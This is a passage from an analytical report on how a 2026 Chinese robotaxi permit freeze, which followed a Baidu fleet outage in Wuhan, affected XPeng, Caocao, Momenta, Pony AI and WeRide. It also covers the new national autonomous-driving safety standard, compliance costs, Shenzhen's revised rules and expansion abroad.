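XPeng announced its robotaxi strategy in November 2025, according to 新浪汽车's *Robotaxi赛道又来狠角！小鹏悠游拿下L4级自动驾驶示范运营资质* (2026). Gasgoo reported that the company planned to introduce three robotaxi models in 2026 and begin pilot operations, but let other companies run the fleets. In January, Guangzhou, where XPeng has its headquarters, gave it a road-test permit. By late February, its robotaxi was undergoing regular Level 4 tests on the city's public roads, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Caixin's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests* (2026) reported the permit in early March, after the company had presented it to the press.

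Later that month, XPeng set up a separate robotaxi unit, and its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, told investors that pilot passenger service would begin in the second half of the year, according to TechNode's *XPeng sets up robotaxi unit, eyes pilot operations* (2026). Aya writes in *XPENG Establishes Robotaxi Business Unit* that the unit was to stay lean and draw on the rest of the company for resources.

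The car is a version of the GX, XPeng's large six-seat SUV. It uses cameras without high-definition maps or lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Baidu and Pony AI rely on both. In a company statement, XPENG (2026) says the car's four chips can perform 3,000 trillion operations a second and the system responds in under 80 milliseconds. At 50 kilometers an hour, the car travels about 1.1 meters in 80 milliseconds.

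This design could make XPeng more sensitive to a freeze than its rivals. A company that needs a detailed map of each new city can do some of the mapping while it waits for a permit. If XPeng's cars can drive in unfamiliar cities without such a map, as the company claims, permits are more likely to limit its expansion. But this hardly mattered in 2026, because XPeng had chosen Guangzhou as its first city and was already testing there.

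### XPeng during the freeze

XPeng did not change the planned start of its robotaxi pilot after the freeze became public. When its first mass-produced robotaxi left the factory in Guangzhou on May 18, the company repeated that pilot operations would begin in the second half of the year. It also set a goal of operating without an onboard safety officer by early 2027. XPeng evidently expected the freeze to be short, although the six-month window left room for some delay.

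In June, XPeng began test rides for its employees, who completed more than 2,000 orders within two months, according to Beijing Business Daily's *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026). That is about 33 orders a day, which two cars could have handled at the 21 daily orders per car that WeRide reports. XPeng probably used more cars, with fewer rides each, but testing on this scale needed few licenses, if any, beyond those it already had.

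XPeng probably put at least a few new cars on Guangzhou's streets in June, when approvals for additional cars were supposed to be on hold. He told investors that the mass-produced robotaxi had completed the test rides, according to the transcript from Stock Alarm, and the first of those cars had left the factory only on May 18. XPeng may have had unused test plates, or Guangzhou may have made an exception, but there is too little evidence to tell which.

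XPeng's first known permit after the freeze came in late August. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on August 27 that it allowed road tests with no safety operator in the driver's seat on designated roads in Guangzhou. The permit covered "Level 1, 2, and 3" test roads, which are grades of road, not levels of automation.

Even without the freeze, XPeng probably could not have used this permit much sooner. A car with an empty driver's seat needs remote assistance, and He said on the second-quarter call that XPeng had only "recently" finished its remote-takeover platform. If the platform was ready in July or August, the formula above gives a delay of a few weeks at most. XPeng might have finished it earlier if it had expected permits in May, but He did not say so.

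### The October approval

On October 8, XPeng named its service YOYO and opened a ride-hailing mini-program, with tests in parts of Guangzhou. It received approval for Level 4 demonstration operations on October 26, according to *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026). This approval corresponds to a demonstration-operation license, so XPeng had moved from the lowest kind of permission to a late-stage one in about nine months, despite the freeze.

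XPeng's approval covers all of Guangzhou. Most companies get permission only for particular areas, according to *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* (郑, 2026). XPeng's actual service was much smaller. Passengers still needed an invitation code, and the company planned to widen its service area gradually.

XPeng did not announce how many cars the approval allows or whether they must carry a safety driver. They most likely carry one for now, because the August permit was for tests and He Xiaopeng had set 2027 as the goal for passenger rides without a safety operator on the second-quarter call.

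Ride numbers also suggest a very small start. In mid-November the published total was still "over 2,000" test orders, according to 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. The figure had been the same in the summer. XPeng may not have updated it, or may have left out rides by invited passengers, but if the service had been growing quickly, the company would have had good reason to publish a higher number.

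XPeng met its published schedule, which promised a start in the second half of the year. The approval came 117 days after July 1. If XPeng had privately hoped to start on that date, the freeze and all other causes together delayed it by just under four months. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because XPeng was still running employee tests in July and needed the results before opening the service to anyone else.

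### XPeng's other plans

Some of XPeng's other goals became vaguer or were pushed back. The target for removing the safety officer was "early 2027" in May but only "next year" on the second-quarter call. If "early" meant by the end of March, the new wording allows up to nine more months. A nine-month slip would be three times the length of the freeze, so the freeze alone could not explain it. He gave no reason for the change and may just have been speaking loosely.

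XPeng's plan for three robotaxi models in 2026 also looked unlikely by mid-November, when it was still presenting only the version based on the GX. The freeze does not explain this well, because designing and building a car does not require a Level 4 license. It may have made the other two models less urgent, but XPeng was also busy with other projects, including four new SUVs for ordinary buyers and a humanoid robot.

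The expansion plan also changed. On the second-quarter call, He Xiaopeng said XPeng would work with ride-hailing platforms in 2027 to expand across major cities in China and abroad. In November the company planned to offer partners a complete package in 2027 and begin large-scale expansion in 2028, starting abroad. The two versions may describe the same plan, with a small start in 2027 and rapid growth in 2028. If this was a delay, XPeng announced it about four months after Chinese cities had begun issuing permits again, and did not attribute it to the freeze.

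XPeng's business model limits the harm from a delay. It wants to earn money from selling vehicles, providing technology and taking a commission on rides, while partners run the local fleets, so a longer freeze would not have left thousands of its own taxis idle. The risk was that potential partners would lose interest or buy from Pony AI, which makes similar arrangements and already had cars in paid service.

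### Caocao's permits and the Hangzhou tests

Caocao had far more robotaxis than XPeng when the freeze began. According to a February 11 report in DoNews' *曹操出行* (2026), the company had put 100 in Hangzhou. In January, it had set a target of 100,000 purpose-built robotaxis by 2030.

In April, Caocao became the first company allowed to test cars on Hangzhou's roads without a safety operator. The exact day is unknown, as with Pony AI's April license in Guangzhou, so the approval may have come just before the freeze or been an exception to it.

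Caocao did not use the permission until July 27, according to *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (Monika, 2026). The tests took place in Hangzhou's Binjiang district, and cars accepted trips only through designated stations. Staff at a remote center monitored every trip and could step in. Caocao classed the program as a road test, even though it carried passengers.

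Caocao began testing 88 to 117 days after its approval, depending on when in April the approval came. That timing is consistent with a delay related to the freeze. Testing started about a month after the industry-wide review ended and six days after Momenta announced its Shenzhen permit. City officials under orders to supervise testing more closely would have been reluctant in May to allow cars on the road with nobody in the driver's seat.

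Ordinary preparation could also explain the wait. Caocao had to connect its cars to the remote center, train staff and test the stations, and three months is not long for that. It had published no start date, and it did not blame the authorities for a late start in its July announcement. The freeze or the review probably accounts for some of the wait, but the evidence is not enough to tell how much. Any delay caused by the review was a side effect of the government's response to Wuhan, since Caocao already had the license it needed.

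The size of Caocao's Hangzhou fleet doesn't show whether the freeze caused a delay either. The fleet had 100 cars in February and again in late July, so it had apparently stopped growing two months before the freeze. Caocao may have wanted to prove that these cars could run without safety drivers before adding more.

### The Eva Cab

On April 24, five days before Bloomberg reported the freeze, Caocao and Geely presented the Eva Cab. Most robotaxis are ordinary cars with self-driving equipment added later. According to *又一家打车平台，进行主驾无安全员测试* (吴, 2026), the Eva Cab's designers planned the sensors and driving system from the start and left out the steering wheel. A station can swap the cab's battery in 60 seconds. Caocao planned to start production in 2027.

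Caocao's version was still due in 2027 when the first engineering prototype came off the production line on October 20, according to Sia (2026), in *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Production Line*. Caocao expects to begin deploying the car that year, possibly in the thousands, and to build and deploy it on a larger scale from 2028.

The freeze ended in the summer of 2026, so it could hardly have delayed Caocao's Eva Cab, which was due to enter production in 2027. The car's lack of a steering wheel is a more serious regulatory problem. The central government's pilot for approving Level 3 and Level 4 models requires a safety officer in the driver's seat, and in an Eva Cab that person would have no wheel to take over with. DoNews lists regulatory compliance among the car's advantages, but Caocao will need either rules that allow such a car or a version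 with conventional controls.

Caocao has not changed its 2030 target of 100,000 robotaxis either, but that is weak evidence that the freeze did no harm. It had just over 250 in early December 2026, so to reach the target four years later, it would have to multiply its fleet by about 400, or by about 4.5 every year. At that pace, losing three months would leave it with about 69,000. The target is a round number, closer to an ambition than to a careful quarterly forecast, which Caocao would surely have lowered after such a delay.

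### New cities for Caocao

Caocao expanded its fleet during 2026, mainly by entering new places. It had just over 100 cars in late March and more than 250 in seven cities and areas by December 4, according to 臧 (2026), in *曹操出行亮相浙江智慧交通博览会 第二代Robotaxi加速落地苏杭*. The places include Hangzhou, Suzhou, Zhuhai, Xi'an and Wuzhen, a tourist town in Zhejiang. Caocao added about 150 cars in 36 weeks, or just over four a week, while Pony AI was adding about eight a day in the summer.

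Caocao has not published when each place allowed its cars, so it is unclear whether its growth stopped between April and July. Most of the steps with known dates came in the autumn. It launched a project in Suzhou's Xiangcheng district on October 27, according to 环球网's *曹操出行物理AI全场景智能通行样板项目落地苏州* (2026). In November it showed a car with an empty driver's seat at a conference in Wuzhen and signed an agreement with the town government to advance road testing, which is still short of a license to carry paying passengers.

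Caocao is most likely to miss a target in Shanghai. On May 15, it announced a plan to put 100 robotaxis in the city's Jiading district during 2026. On August 3, it signed another Shanghai agreement with the transport company Dazhong, but neither company gave a launch date, fleet size or starting area (Monika, 2026, *CaoCao Inc., Dazhong Transportation plan Shanghai Robotaxi partnership*). Shanghai was not among the five places that 臧 named in December. It could be one of the other two, but there was no announcement that the 100 cars had arrived.

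If Caocao misses that target, the freeze alone probably won't explain it. The company made the plan more than two weeks after the freeze became public, so it must have allowed for some delay. It also had about five months to meet it after permits began to return. Local approvals, the supply of cars or a change of priorities could be responsible.

In 2026, Caocao has treated its regulatory work as still to be done. Its agreement with Dazhong calls for limited demonstration operations first, with the two companies coordinating approvals and fleet supervision. In December, Caocao spoke of testing driverless operation "steadily" in Hangzhou and Suzhou before expanding to station transfers, city-center trips and tourist routes. None of these announcements blamed the freeze for a delay. But Caocao needs the goodwill of city officials and has good reason not to criticize them publicly, so the freeze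 may still have delayed it.

### Momenta in Shenzhen

Momenta's permit for road tests in Shenzhen was among the first issued after the freeze, The Star reported. Pony AI, which has a far larger fleet, had to wait until November 30 for its permit in Changsha. This suggests that regulators did not give established operators priority. Shenzhen's looser new rules also helped Momenta.

Momenta was already an established applicant, though. By July, carmakers had installed its driver-assistance systems in more than 800,000 vehicles, according to Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026). Its robotaxis were already in Shanghai and Suzhou, and in January it had received permits for road testing and demonstration application in Wuxi.

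Momenta still had to start again with road tests in Shenzhen, because permission in one Chinese city does not carry over to the next. A newcomer that wants to operate in ten cities has to go through the same permit stages ten times. A national freeze can interrupt that process in several cities at once, while a company like XPeng, which is concentrating on one city, may not need a new permit during the freeze.

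Momenta had not published a date for Shenzhen before the freeze, so its delay there is unknown. The delay was at most 14 weeks, the time between the ministries' April meeting and the announcement, and it was that long only if Momenta was ready to receive a permit on the day of the meeting. Shenzhen was revising its rules during those months, and Momenta might have had to wait for the revised rules anyway. The revision could also have brought its permit forward.

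### Plans and outcomes

The table lists the newcomers' dated plans and permits. It leaves out Hello, whose suspension in Zhuzhou began months before the freeze, and Caocao's plan for 100 cars in Shanghai, which came after April 29.

| Company | Plan before the freeze | First later permit | Slip and likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng | Pilot passenger service in Guangzhou in the second half of 2026 | Late August: tests with an empty driver's seat; approval for passenger trials followed on October 26 | None against the plan; at most 117 days if it had aimed for July 1 |
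| XPeng | Three robotaxi models in 2026 | No license needed to develop them | Only one model by mid-November; no stated cause, and the freeze is unlikely |
| Caocao | Tests without a safety operator in Hangzhou, approved in April with no published start date | None needed; tests began on July 27 | Unknown, but under four months; the review or freeze may explain part |
| Caocao | Eva Cab production in 2027 and 100,000 robotaxis by 2030 | No dated permit announced | None so far |
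| Momenta | Expansion to more cities, with no published date for Shenzhen | July 21: road tests in Shenzhen | Unknown, but at most 14 weeks; the freeze or the city's rule changes could explain it |

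## Do stricter safety rules favor the established operators?

China's stricter rules probably favor companies with money and engineering experience, but these are not always the companies with the most robotaxis. XPeng and Momenta were newcomers but have both the money and the experience, while Baidu, the largest operator, had the failure that led to the freeze. The most important new rule, a mandatory national safety standard, does not take effect until July 1, 2027, so it did not directly bar anyone from the market in 2026.

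Pony AI's chief executive, James Peng, expects the rules to thin out the competition. In the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* on May 26, he told an analyst that high standards would "filter out unqualified players, and further raise the entry barrier" for new ones. He expected this in the medium to long term. For it to happen, four things have to be true:

- The rules demand something that weak companies cannot already do.
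- Established operators can meet the demand sooner or more cheaply than newcomers.
- Newcomers cannot catch up by buying the technology or finding a rich partner.
- Officials enforce the rules and do not make entry easier in other ways.

### The national standard

The industry ministry published a near-final version of the standard, GB 44721-2026, for comment from June 17 to 24, and the national standards authorities approved the standard on July 30, according to the ministry's August 4 announcement. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers passenger and freight vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024 that companies could legally ignore.

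The ministry started work on the new standard in 2025, and IGARR's *China* (2026) described its contents on March 26, five days before the cars stopped in Wuhan. Officials may have tightened some clauses after the outage, but Peng's "high standards" would have come without it.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver. The manufacturer has to manage safety from design through production and use, and test the system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. An independent laboratory then runs its own tests. The manufacturer also has to compile a safety file, which *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* (刘, 2026) describes as a chain of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim might be that the car can stop safely after losing a sensor, the argument would be the reason it can, and the evidence would be test results.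 A company can no longer rely on the total distance its cars have driven, because it has to show under what conditions they drove and how they handled faults.

That weakens one advantage of the established operators, their millions of kilometers driven without incident. Those kilometers are useful evidence, but they may not include the fault that matters. A newcomer can create that fault deliberately on a test track.

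The standard may not apply to most robotaxis now operating, because the ministry calls it a baseline for approving vehicle models and most robotaxis run on trial permits and temporary plates. Shanghai's new rules, in force since October 30, require vehicle approval and registration for full commercial service, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running list of regulations compiled with AI tools and checked with experts in China. In a city with such rules, a company could probably continue trials without meeting the standard but could not offer full commercial service.

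### When a whole fleet loses its connection

Two clauses in the June draft are directly relevant to Wuhan. A Level 4 system must not depend on remote assistance to drive, and must keep doing all the driving while it receives help, 刘 reports. If communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably using its onboard system, according to 凤凰网科技. The final text also covers remote assistance, TechNode reports.

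These clauses matter because cars that share a connection can all fail at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each gets stuck on average once in 1,000 days because of a fault of its own. The operator should expect about one stuck car a day, and the chance of 100 on the same day is practically zero. But if every car stops when it loses contact with the same server, one server fault can stop all 1,000. Making each car more reliable doesn't prevent that, so the operator has to give the cars a safe way to continue without the server.

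According to the unconfirmed account of the Wuhan outage, the cars' fallback was to stop where they were, including on the city's second and third ring roads. Stopping in place brings a car to rest quickly and requires little of a damaged system, but it leaves passengers in moving traffic and creates an obstacle for other drivers.

Pulling over is harder because the car has to keep watching the traffic, steering and braking for about 13 seconds with whatever equipment still works. At 60 kilometers an hour, a five-second lane change covers about 83 meters, and gentle braking at 2 meters per second squared takes another 69. Engineers fit redundant hardware so that the car can still pull over if its main computer or a key sensor fails.

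A lost connection is much easier to handle, because everything in the car still works. If the account of Wuhan is right, Baidu's cars had the equipment to reach the roadside and lacked only the instruction, or the permission, to use it. The requirement most relevant to the outage may therefore be one of the cheaper ones to meet, involving mainly software and testing. It would not keep out many competent newcomers.

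The final standard seems to rule out stopping in the lane as a normal response. According to *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (沐梓, 2026), a trade-press commentary on the standard, a Level 4 car must move to a safe area before it stops. That may sometimes be impossible, for example on an elevated road with no shoulder, so much will depend on what testers accept as safe.

Pony AI says its cars already work this way and can drive without a network or satellite signal. Its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told investors that remote staff give only high-level guidance, so a mistaken command or a network delay cannot cause a crash. Peng said the cars would "always safely pull over", even in an extreme system failure.

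These are Pony AI's own descriptions. Lou's contrast with a car that "simply stops dead" on a fast road, made eight weeks after Wuhan, obviously referred to Baidu. Pony AI did not present a test that disconnected a large part of its fleet at once. Such a test would be the best evidence for its claim, and the new standard's evidence requirements may encourage companies to run one.

### The cost of compliance

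There is no official estimate of what the standard will cost. Xinhua's June report on the draft mentioned "reasonable" expected costs and benefits but gave no figures. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, said that redundant systems, more powerful chips and safety files would raise carmakers' costs, and that insurance would cost more too. He expected mass production to bring the costs down, as it had for the driver-assistance systems of the carmaker BYD.

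Whether such costs favor a large operator depends on how they grow with the fleet:

compliance cost per car = F / N + v

F is the cost a company pays once, such as preparing a safety file, N is the number of cars, and v is the cost that comes with every car, such as a second computer. A large fleet spreads F more thinly but gets no such relief on v. If F were 30 million yuan, purely for illustration, the result would look like this:

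| Fleet | Cars | One-time cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| Pony AI, end of September | 2,768 | about 10,800 yuan |
| Caocao, early December | 250 | 120,000 yuan |
| A small start-up | 50 | 600,000 yuan |

On these numbers, Peng is right about the start-up, which would pay more per car for the file than for the car itself. But a company's survival depends on whether it can afford the total, and 30 million yuan is about 0.1% of XPeng's third-quarter revenue and roughly 10% of Pony AI's. XPeng also buys chips, brakes and steering systems for its ordinary cars, so it may pay less for redundant parts than a robotaxi company with a few thousand vehicles.

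The other burdens vary in the same way.

| Requirement | What drives the cost | Who is likely to have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety file and laboratory tests | Number of vehicle models | Large fleets with few models |
| Redundant hardware | Number of cars and purchasing volume | Carmakers and large operators |
| Coping without a connection | Software, plus any changes to older cars | Companies whose cars already do it |
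| Earlier test experience | Time and test cars | Companies already testing |
| Remote safety officers | Number of cars in service | Operators allowed to use fewer staff |
| Rescue teams | Area served and cars stuck at once | Operators with many cars close together |

The paperwork covers several sets of rules. Mandatory rules on recording data from automated driving took effect in January 2026, and rules on cybersecurity and software updates have applied to new applications for model approval since July, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The draft road safety law would add a test of whether each model obeys traffic rules. Most of this work is done per model or per company, which supports Peng's argument.

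Staffing rules less clearly favor the established operators. Shanghai's new rules call for one remote safety officer for each driverless car in testing or demonstration service, though one officer may cover up to three cars with approval. Jiangmen, a smaller city in Guangdong province, requires at least one officer for every three cars.

The number of cars each safety officer may supervise can decide whether a service makes money. If a car completes 21 rides a day at 20 yuan each, it takes in about 153,000 yuan a year. If an officer costs 100,000 yuan a year and the service runs two shifts, one officer per car costs 200,000 yuan, while one for every three cars costs about 67,000 yuan per car. At the stricter ratio, the operator loses money on every car, so a larger fleet only increases its losses. An established company gains an advantage only if its record persuades officials to allow it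 the looser ratio sooner.

An operator needs rescue teams wherever its cars go, so a small fleet needs more crews per car than a large one covering the same area. Shanghai requires companies to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. A crew that averages 20 kilometers an hour in traffic can travel 5 kilometers in that time and cover at most about 79 square kilometers. A service area of 1,000 square kilometers, like Pony AI's in Guangzhou, would therefore need at least 13 crews on duty, or about one for every 77 cars in a fleet of 1,000 and one for every four in a fleet of 50. A newcomer can avoid this expense by starting in a single district, as Caocao did in Hangzhou, but then passengers can make fewer trips.

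That advantage disappears when a whole fleet stops. If 100 cars are stuck and each takes a crew 20 minutes, 13 crews need more than two and a half hours to reach them all. Lou said Pony AI's rescue staff arrive "within minutes", which is plausible for one car but doesn't show how quickly they could reach a hundred. Operators are unlikely to pay for enough crews to handle a stoppage that large, so preventing one is far more useful than responding to it.

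Requirements for earlier experience take more time than money to meet. Jiangmen requires a minimum record of testing and demonstration before a company may charge fares, and Shenzhen's Pingshan district raises its thresholds at each stage. If a city required 100,000 kilometers, ten cars driving 200 kilometers a day would need 50 days. That would be shorter than the longest delay caused by the freeze, though a newcomer might have to repeat the driving in other cities.

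### Shenzhen's revised regulation

Shenzhen made it easier to get cars onto the road while the national standard was becoming stricter. The standing committee of the city's legislature amended the city's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles on May 25, during the freeze, and the changes took effect on July 1. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls this the first major revision of China's earliest local law on autonomous vehicles.

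Shenzhen's plans to ease road testing predate the Wuhan outage. The city's transport bureau proposed lower barriers to testing in October 2025, according to *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing* (Greg, 2025). The draft rules would encourage services that cross district lines and have districts accept one another's test results. The outage evidently did not change the city's plans much.

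The revised regulation is more cautious than "lowered barriers" suggests. Article 14 directs city departments to improve the conditions for test-vehicle applications, taking into account the applicant's abilities and the state of the technology. It also supports testing cars in batches if they share the same model, architecture and system. Article 17 allows the city to explore opening all of its territory to tests, demonstrations and commercial pilots, but the government must first write separate rules. Driverless cars must still keep to areas the traffic police designate.

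Batch testing may well help established operators most, because a company adding 500 identical cars avoids far more repeated inspections than one adding five. Taking the applicant's abilities into account could also favor a company with a long record. Newcomers benefit from simpler applications, and Momenta obtained its road-test permit three weeks after the changes took effect. But the same revision makes it easier for Pony AI to grow in a city where it already has customers.

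Another provision helps companies with experience elsewhere by letting them submit a car's test records from another province, although they still need Shenzhen's confirmation and a temporary plate. The legislature did not add this provision in 2026, so it cannot explain why entry became easier in July.

Some of the regulation's requirements could hurt a newcomer. A Level 4 car generally needs manual controls, so Caocao's Eva Cab, which has no steering wheel, would have to qualify for an exception for special types or uses. Manufacturers and sellers must also provide technical support or rescue in serious emergencies, including when a passenger asks for it. A company that fails to set up such a service and then ignores an order to do so faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum, about $75,000, would not force a serious competitor out of the market.

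Shenzhen's rule on breakdowns is looser than the national one. In Shenzhen, a Level 4 car with a fault must turn on its hazard lights and drive to a place where it does not block traffic, or take measures such as slowing down or using remote assistance. Remote assistance is useless when the fault is a lost connection. From July 2027, a model that meets Shenzhen's rule could still fail to get national approval.

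### The largest operator's failure

Peng treats experience as protection, but Baidu had more experience carrying passengers than any other Chinese operator and still had the outage. The size of its fleet made the consequences worse. A newcomer with ten cars could have had the same server fault and blocked only a few lanes.

Large fleets also contain older cars. If a new rule requires different hardware, an operator with 1,000 vehicles has to modify or retire them, while a newcomer can build its first cars to comply. Companies have 11 months between the standard's approval and its effective date, which may be enough to update software but is a short time to redesign a car. Baidu has not disclosed whether its cars need physical changes.

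Stricter rules could therefore help Pony AI without helping established operators in general. If Pony AI's cars work as Lou says, the company would gain an advantage over Baidu as well as over weak start-ups. This may be the most favorable reading of Peng's claim, since he was speaking to Pony AI's shareholders and called the company the industry leader.

Newcomers welcomed the standard too. Rao Qing, an executive at Momenta, told Liu that stricter regulation would drive out bad products and keep good ones. Momenta had no robotaxi fleet comparable to Pony AI's, but it had a great deal of engineering experience, having supplied 65% of the Chinese market for independently developed city driver-assistance systems in the year to February 2026. Both companies expect to be among the survivors. Their statements are weak evidence of which companies will fail, because a company that expected to fail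 would be unlikely to say so in public.

The permits issued after the review are better evidence, and so far they do not show a higher barrier to entry. Momenta entered Shenzhen, and XPeng went from test permits to citywide demonstration operation in Guangzhou. But both are well funded, and the national standard was not yet in force. If Peng is right, the effect should appear after July 2027, with small companies failing to get models approved, leaving the business or selling themselves to larger ones.

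### One company's fault or the whole industry's?

WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, also wanted high safety standards. But he argued for targeted rules modeled on aviation and warned against blanket crackdowns, according to the machine-written digest attached to Caixin's May article. After an aircraft accident, investigators look for the cause, and regulators can ground the affected model while other aircraft keep flying. They did this with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes.

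By that logic, officials should have stopped Baidu's cars until they understood the fault and let its rivals continue to expand. This would also give companies a stronger incentive to invest in safety. If one operator's failure stops everyone's permits, a company's own safety spending does not protect it.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect, though. Aviation regulators can target a problem because they know which aircraft share a part or a program and investigators publish their findings. No such findings were public after Wuhan. Other robotaxi companies also use remote assistance and central servers, and in April officials may not have known which of them had a similar weakness.

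A general review made sense in those circumstances. The ministries were also checking the cities' supervision, and they would have learned little about that from inspecting Baidu alone.

The case for freezing everyone's licenses is weaker. A freeze is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of another failure × harm from that failure > cost of the delay

If a pause costs the industry 100 million yuan and another mass outage would do 500 million yuan of harm, the freeze has to lower the chance of an outage by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. It was unlikely to do that by itself, because thousands of licensed cars stayed on the road with whatever faults they had. The freeze mainly kept the problem from growing while officials investigated. They could have inspected the existing fleets and continued to license companies that passed, which is close to what Han wanted.

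The review ended without published findings, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it found faults at other companies. The general approach looks much better if it did, but Han had a strong case if every other operator passed.

Newer rules make it easier for officials to target one company instead of the whole industry. Shanghai's measures require a company to suspend operations immediately and report after certain serious crashes or events. Article 101 of the draft road safety law would let authorities order a particular manufacturer to stop using an unsafe automated driving system or to recall it. These powers do not guarantee a targeted response. The trial rules already allowed one, as Hello's suspension in Zhuzhou had shown, but officials still froze licenses nationwide after Wuhan.

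## Did the freeze push Chinese firms to expand abroad?

The license freeze probably did little to speed up Chinese robotaxi companies' expansion abroad. Pony AI, WeRide and Baidu all opened or enlarged foreign services after April 29, 2026, but most of these grew out of plans and partnerships from 2025 or early 2026. WeRide had about the same share of its cars abroad at the end of July as at the end of April. The main possible exception is Pony AI, which in April planned to have over 1,000 cars abroad and in August raised that number to over 4,000. It gave no dates for reaching these totals.

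The freeze gave companies a reason to look abroad. A new car without a Chinese permit earns nothing in China, and a company that can't add cars at home may want to show investors growth elsewhere. If the freeze strongly influenced their plans, companies should have set bigger targets, entered new countries and sent more cars out of China in the months after April. Their launches should match what they had announced before the freeze if they were following earlier plans.

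### Earlier plans and later launches

The table sets the main foreign steps after April 29 against what already existed.

| After the freeze became public | Before |
|---|---|
| June 12: Baidu gets approval for a robotaxi service in eastern Switzerland | Partnership with the Swiss bus operator PostBus since October 2025 |
| August 14: Pony AI and Uber plan over 2,000 cars in Europe | First agreement with Uber in May 2025; Zagreb agreement in March 2026 |
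| August 20: Baidu's cars join Uber's app in Dubai | Baidu's commercial service in Dubai since March 2026 |
| September 7–9: Pony AI offers driverless rides in Doha | Commercial service since about December 2025 |
| September 10: Pony AI announces driverless passenger tests in Zagreb | Paid service since April 8, 2026 |
| September: WeRide gets a Spanish license | Technical preparation for Madrid, under way by mid-May at the latest |
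| End of October: WeRide has about 600 cars in the Middle East | Goal of more than 500 in 2026, set in late 2025 |
| By November: Pony AI signs a memorandum on Kazakhstan | Apparently new |

On March 26, five days before the cars stopped in Wuhan, Pony AI agreed to take part in a robotaxi service in Zagreb. Under the agreement, described in *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, Pony AI supplies the driving system, the Croatian company Verne owns and runs the cars, and the ride-hailing company Uber brings in customers. Paid rides began on April 8. The first service area covered about 90 square kilometers, including the airport, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026).

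Pony AI started even earlier in Doha, the capital of Qatar. It began road tests there in August 2025 and moved to commercial service within four months, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Achieves Phased Progress in Doha Robotaxi Commercial Operations* (2026). Passengers book through an app run by Mowasalat, the national transport company. The September rides were the first in the city without safety staff on board, but Pony AI offered them as an experience program during a transport conference, and regular driverless service was still the next step.

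WeRide announced a Madrid pilot after the freeze report, but it had started working on the city earlier. On the May 13 investor call, chief executive Tony Han said the company had already spent "a lot of time" on Madrid's difficult traffic situations, according to WeRide. The September license lets it test its cars in Spain and start mapping the Madrid region, so it is still some way from carrying paying passengers there.

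Two other projects fell behind, even though the freeze should have made them more attractive. WeRide had planned to start a fully driverless public service in Zurich in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *WeRide (WRD) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. In May, it was still "progressing toward" that goal. By November, it was running a robotaxi service in the canton of Zurich with the Swiss national railway, but it did not describe the cars as driverless.

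Pony AI moved slowly in Dubai. *Pony.ai Advances Dual-Engine Strategy with Dubai Driverless Robotaxi Deployment* says the company had a permit for road trials there from September 2025 and aimed to start commercial service in 2026. In late September 2026 the launch was still planned for "later this year" (Xia 2026, *Letter from Mideast*), and Pony AI's November results did not announce a launch. If the company had wanted to replace lost Chinese growth quickly, Dubai would have been an obvious place to start, since it had already tested there for months.

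WeRide also expanded slowly abroad. Between May and November, the number of countries where it was active rose from 12 to 13, and the number where it held permits rose from eight to nine.

### WeRide's cars in the Gulf

WeRide is the best company for testing whether cars moved abroad, because it publishes separate figures for some foreign fleets.

| 2026 | Worldwide | Abroad | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
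| April 30 | about 1,300 | about 300, all foreign markets | 23% |
| July 31 | over 1,800 | about 400, Middle East only | 22% |
| October 31 | over 2,300 | about 600, Middle East only | 26% |

The two later figures leave out Singapore and Europe, so the true foreign shares were somewhat higher. If WeRide had 40 cars in those places in July, the share would have been 24%. Either way, the share barely changed during the freeze and rose mainly in the following three months, when Chinese cities were issuing permits again.

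That timing does not fully rule out an effect. WeRide has to build the cars, ship them and get local approval, so a decision made in May might show up only in the autumn. But the company was already planning to expand well before May. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, WeRide (2025) reported over 100 robotaxis in the Middle East and planned for more than 500 in 2026. By the end of October 2026, it had about 600. Even if every car above 500 was due to the freeze, that would be about 100 cars, or about 4% of the worldwide fleet.

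WeRide also has a larger commitment with Uber to deploy at least 1,200 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh by 2027. In May, two weeks after the freeze became public, Han told investors that the company "remained on track" for it, so the target already existed by then. If the deadline is the end of 2027, WeRide has to add about 43 cars a month from November 2026, fewer than the 67 a month it added from August to October. If the deadline is the start of 2027, it has to add 300 a month and will almost certainly miss the target.

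Some of these cars may not be carrying passengers. Xia wrote in late September that WeRide had deployed "more than 200" robotaxis in the Middle East, about half of what the company had reported for July. The lower figure may be out of date, or it may count only cars in active service.

By May, WeRide was running a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, and its service in Abu Dhabi covered about 70% of the city's core. It also had a public service with Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company, in Singapore, where the first cars were deployed in the second half of 2025. But Han said "regional tensions" were keeping some of the Gulf cars less busy than usual, so moving cars there to avoid regulatory risk would have exposed WeRide to political risk.

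### Is foreign business better business?

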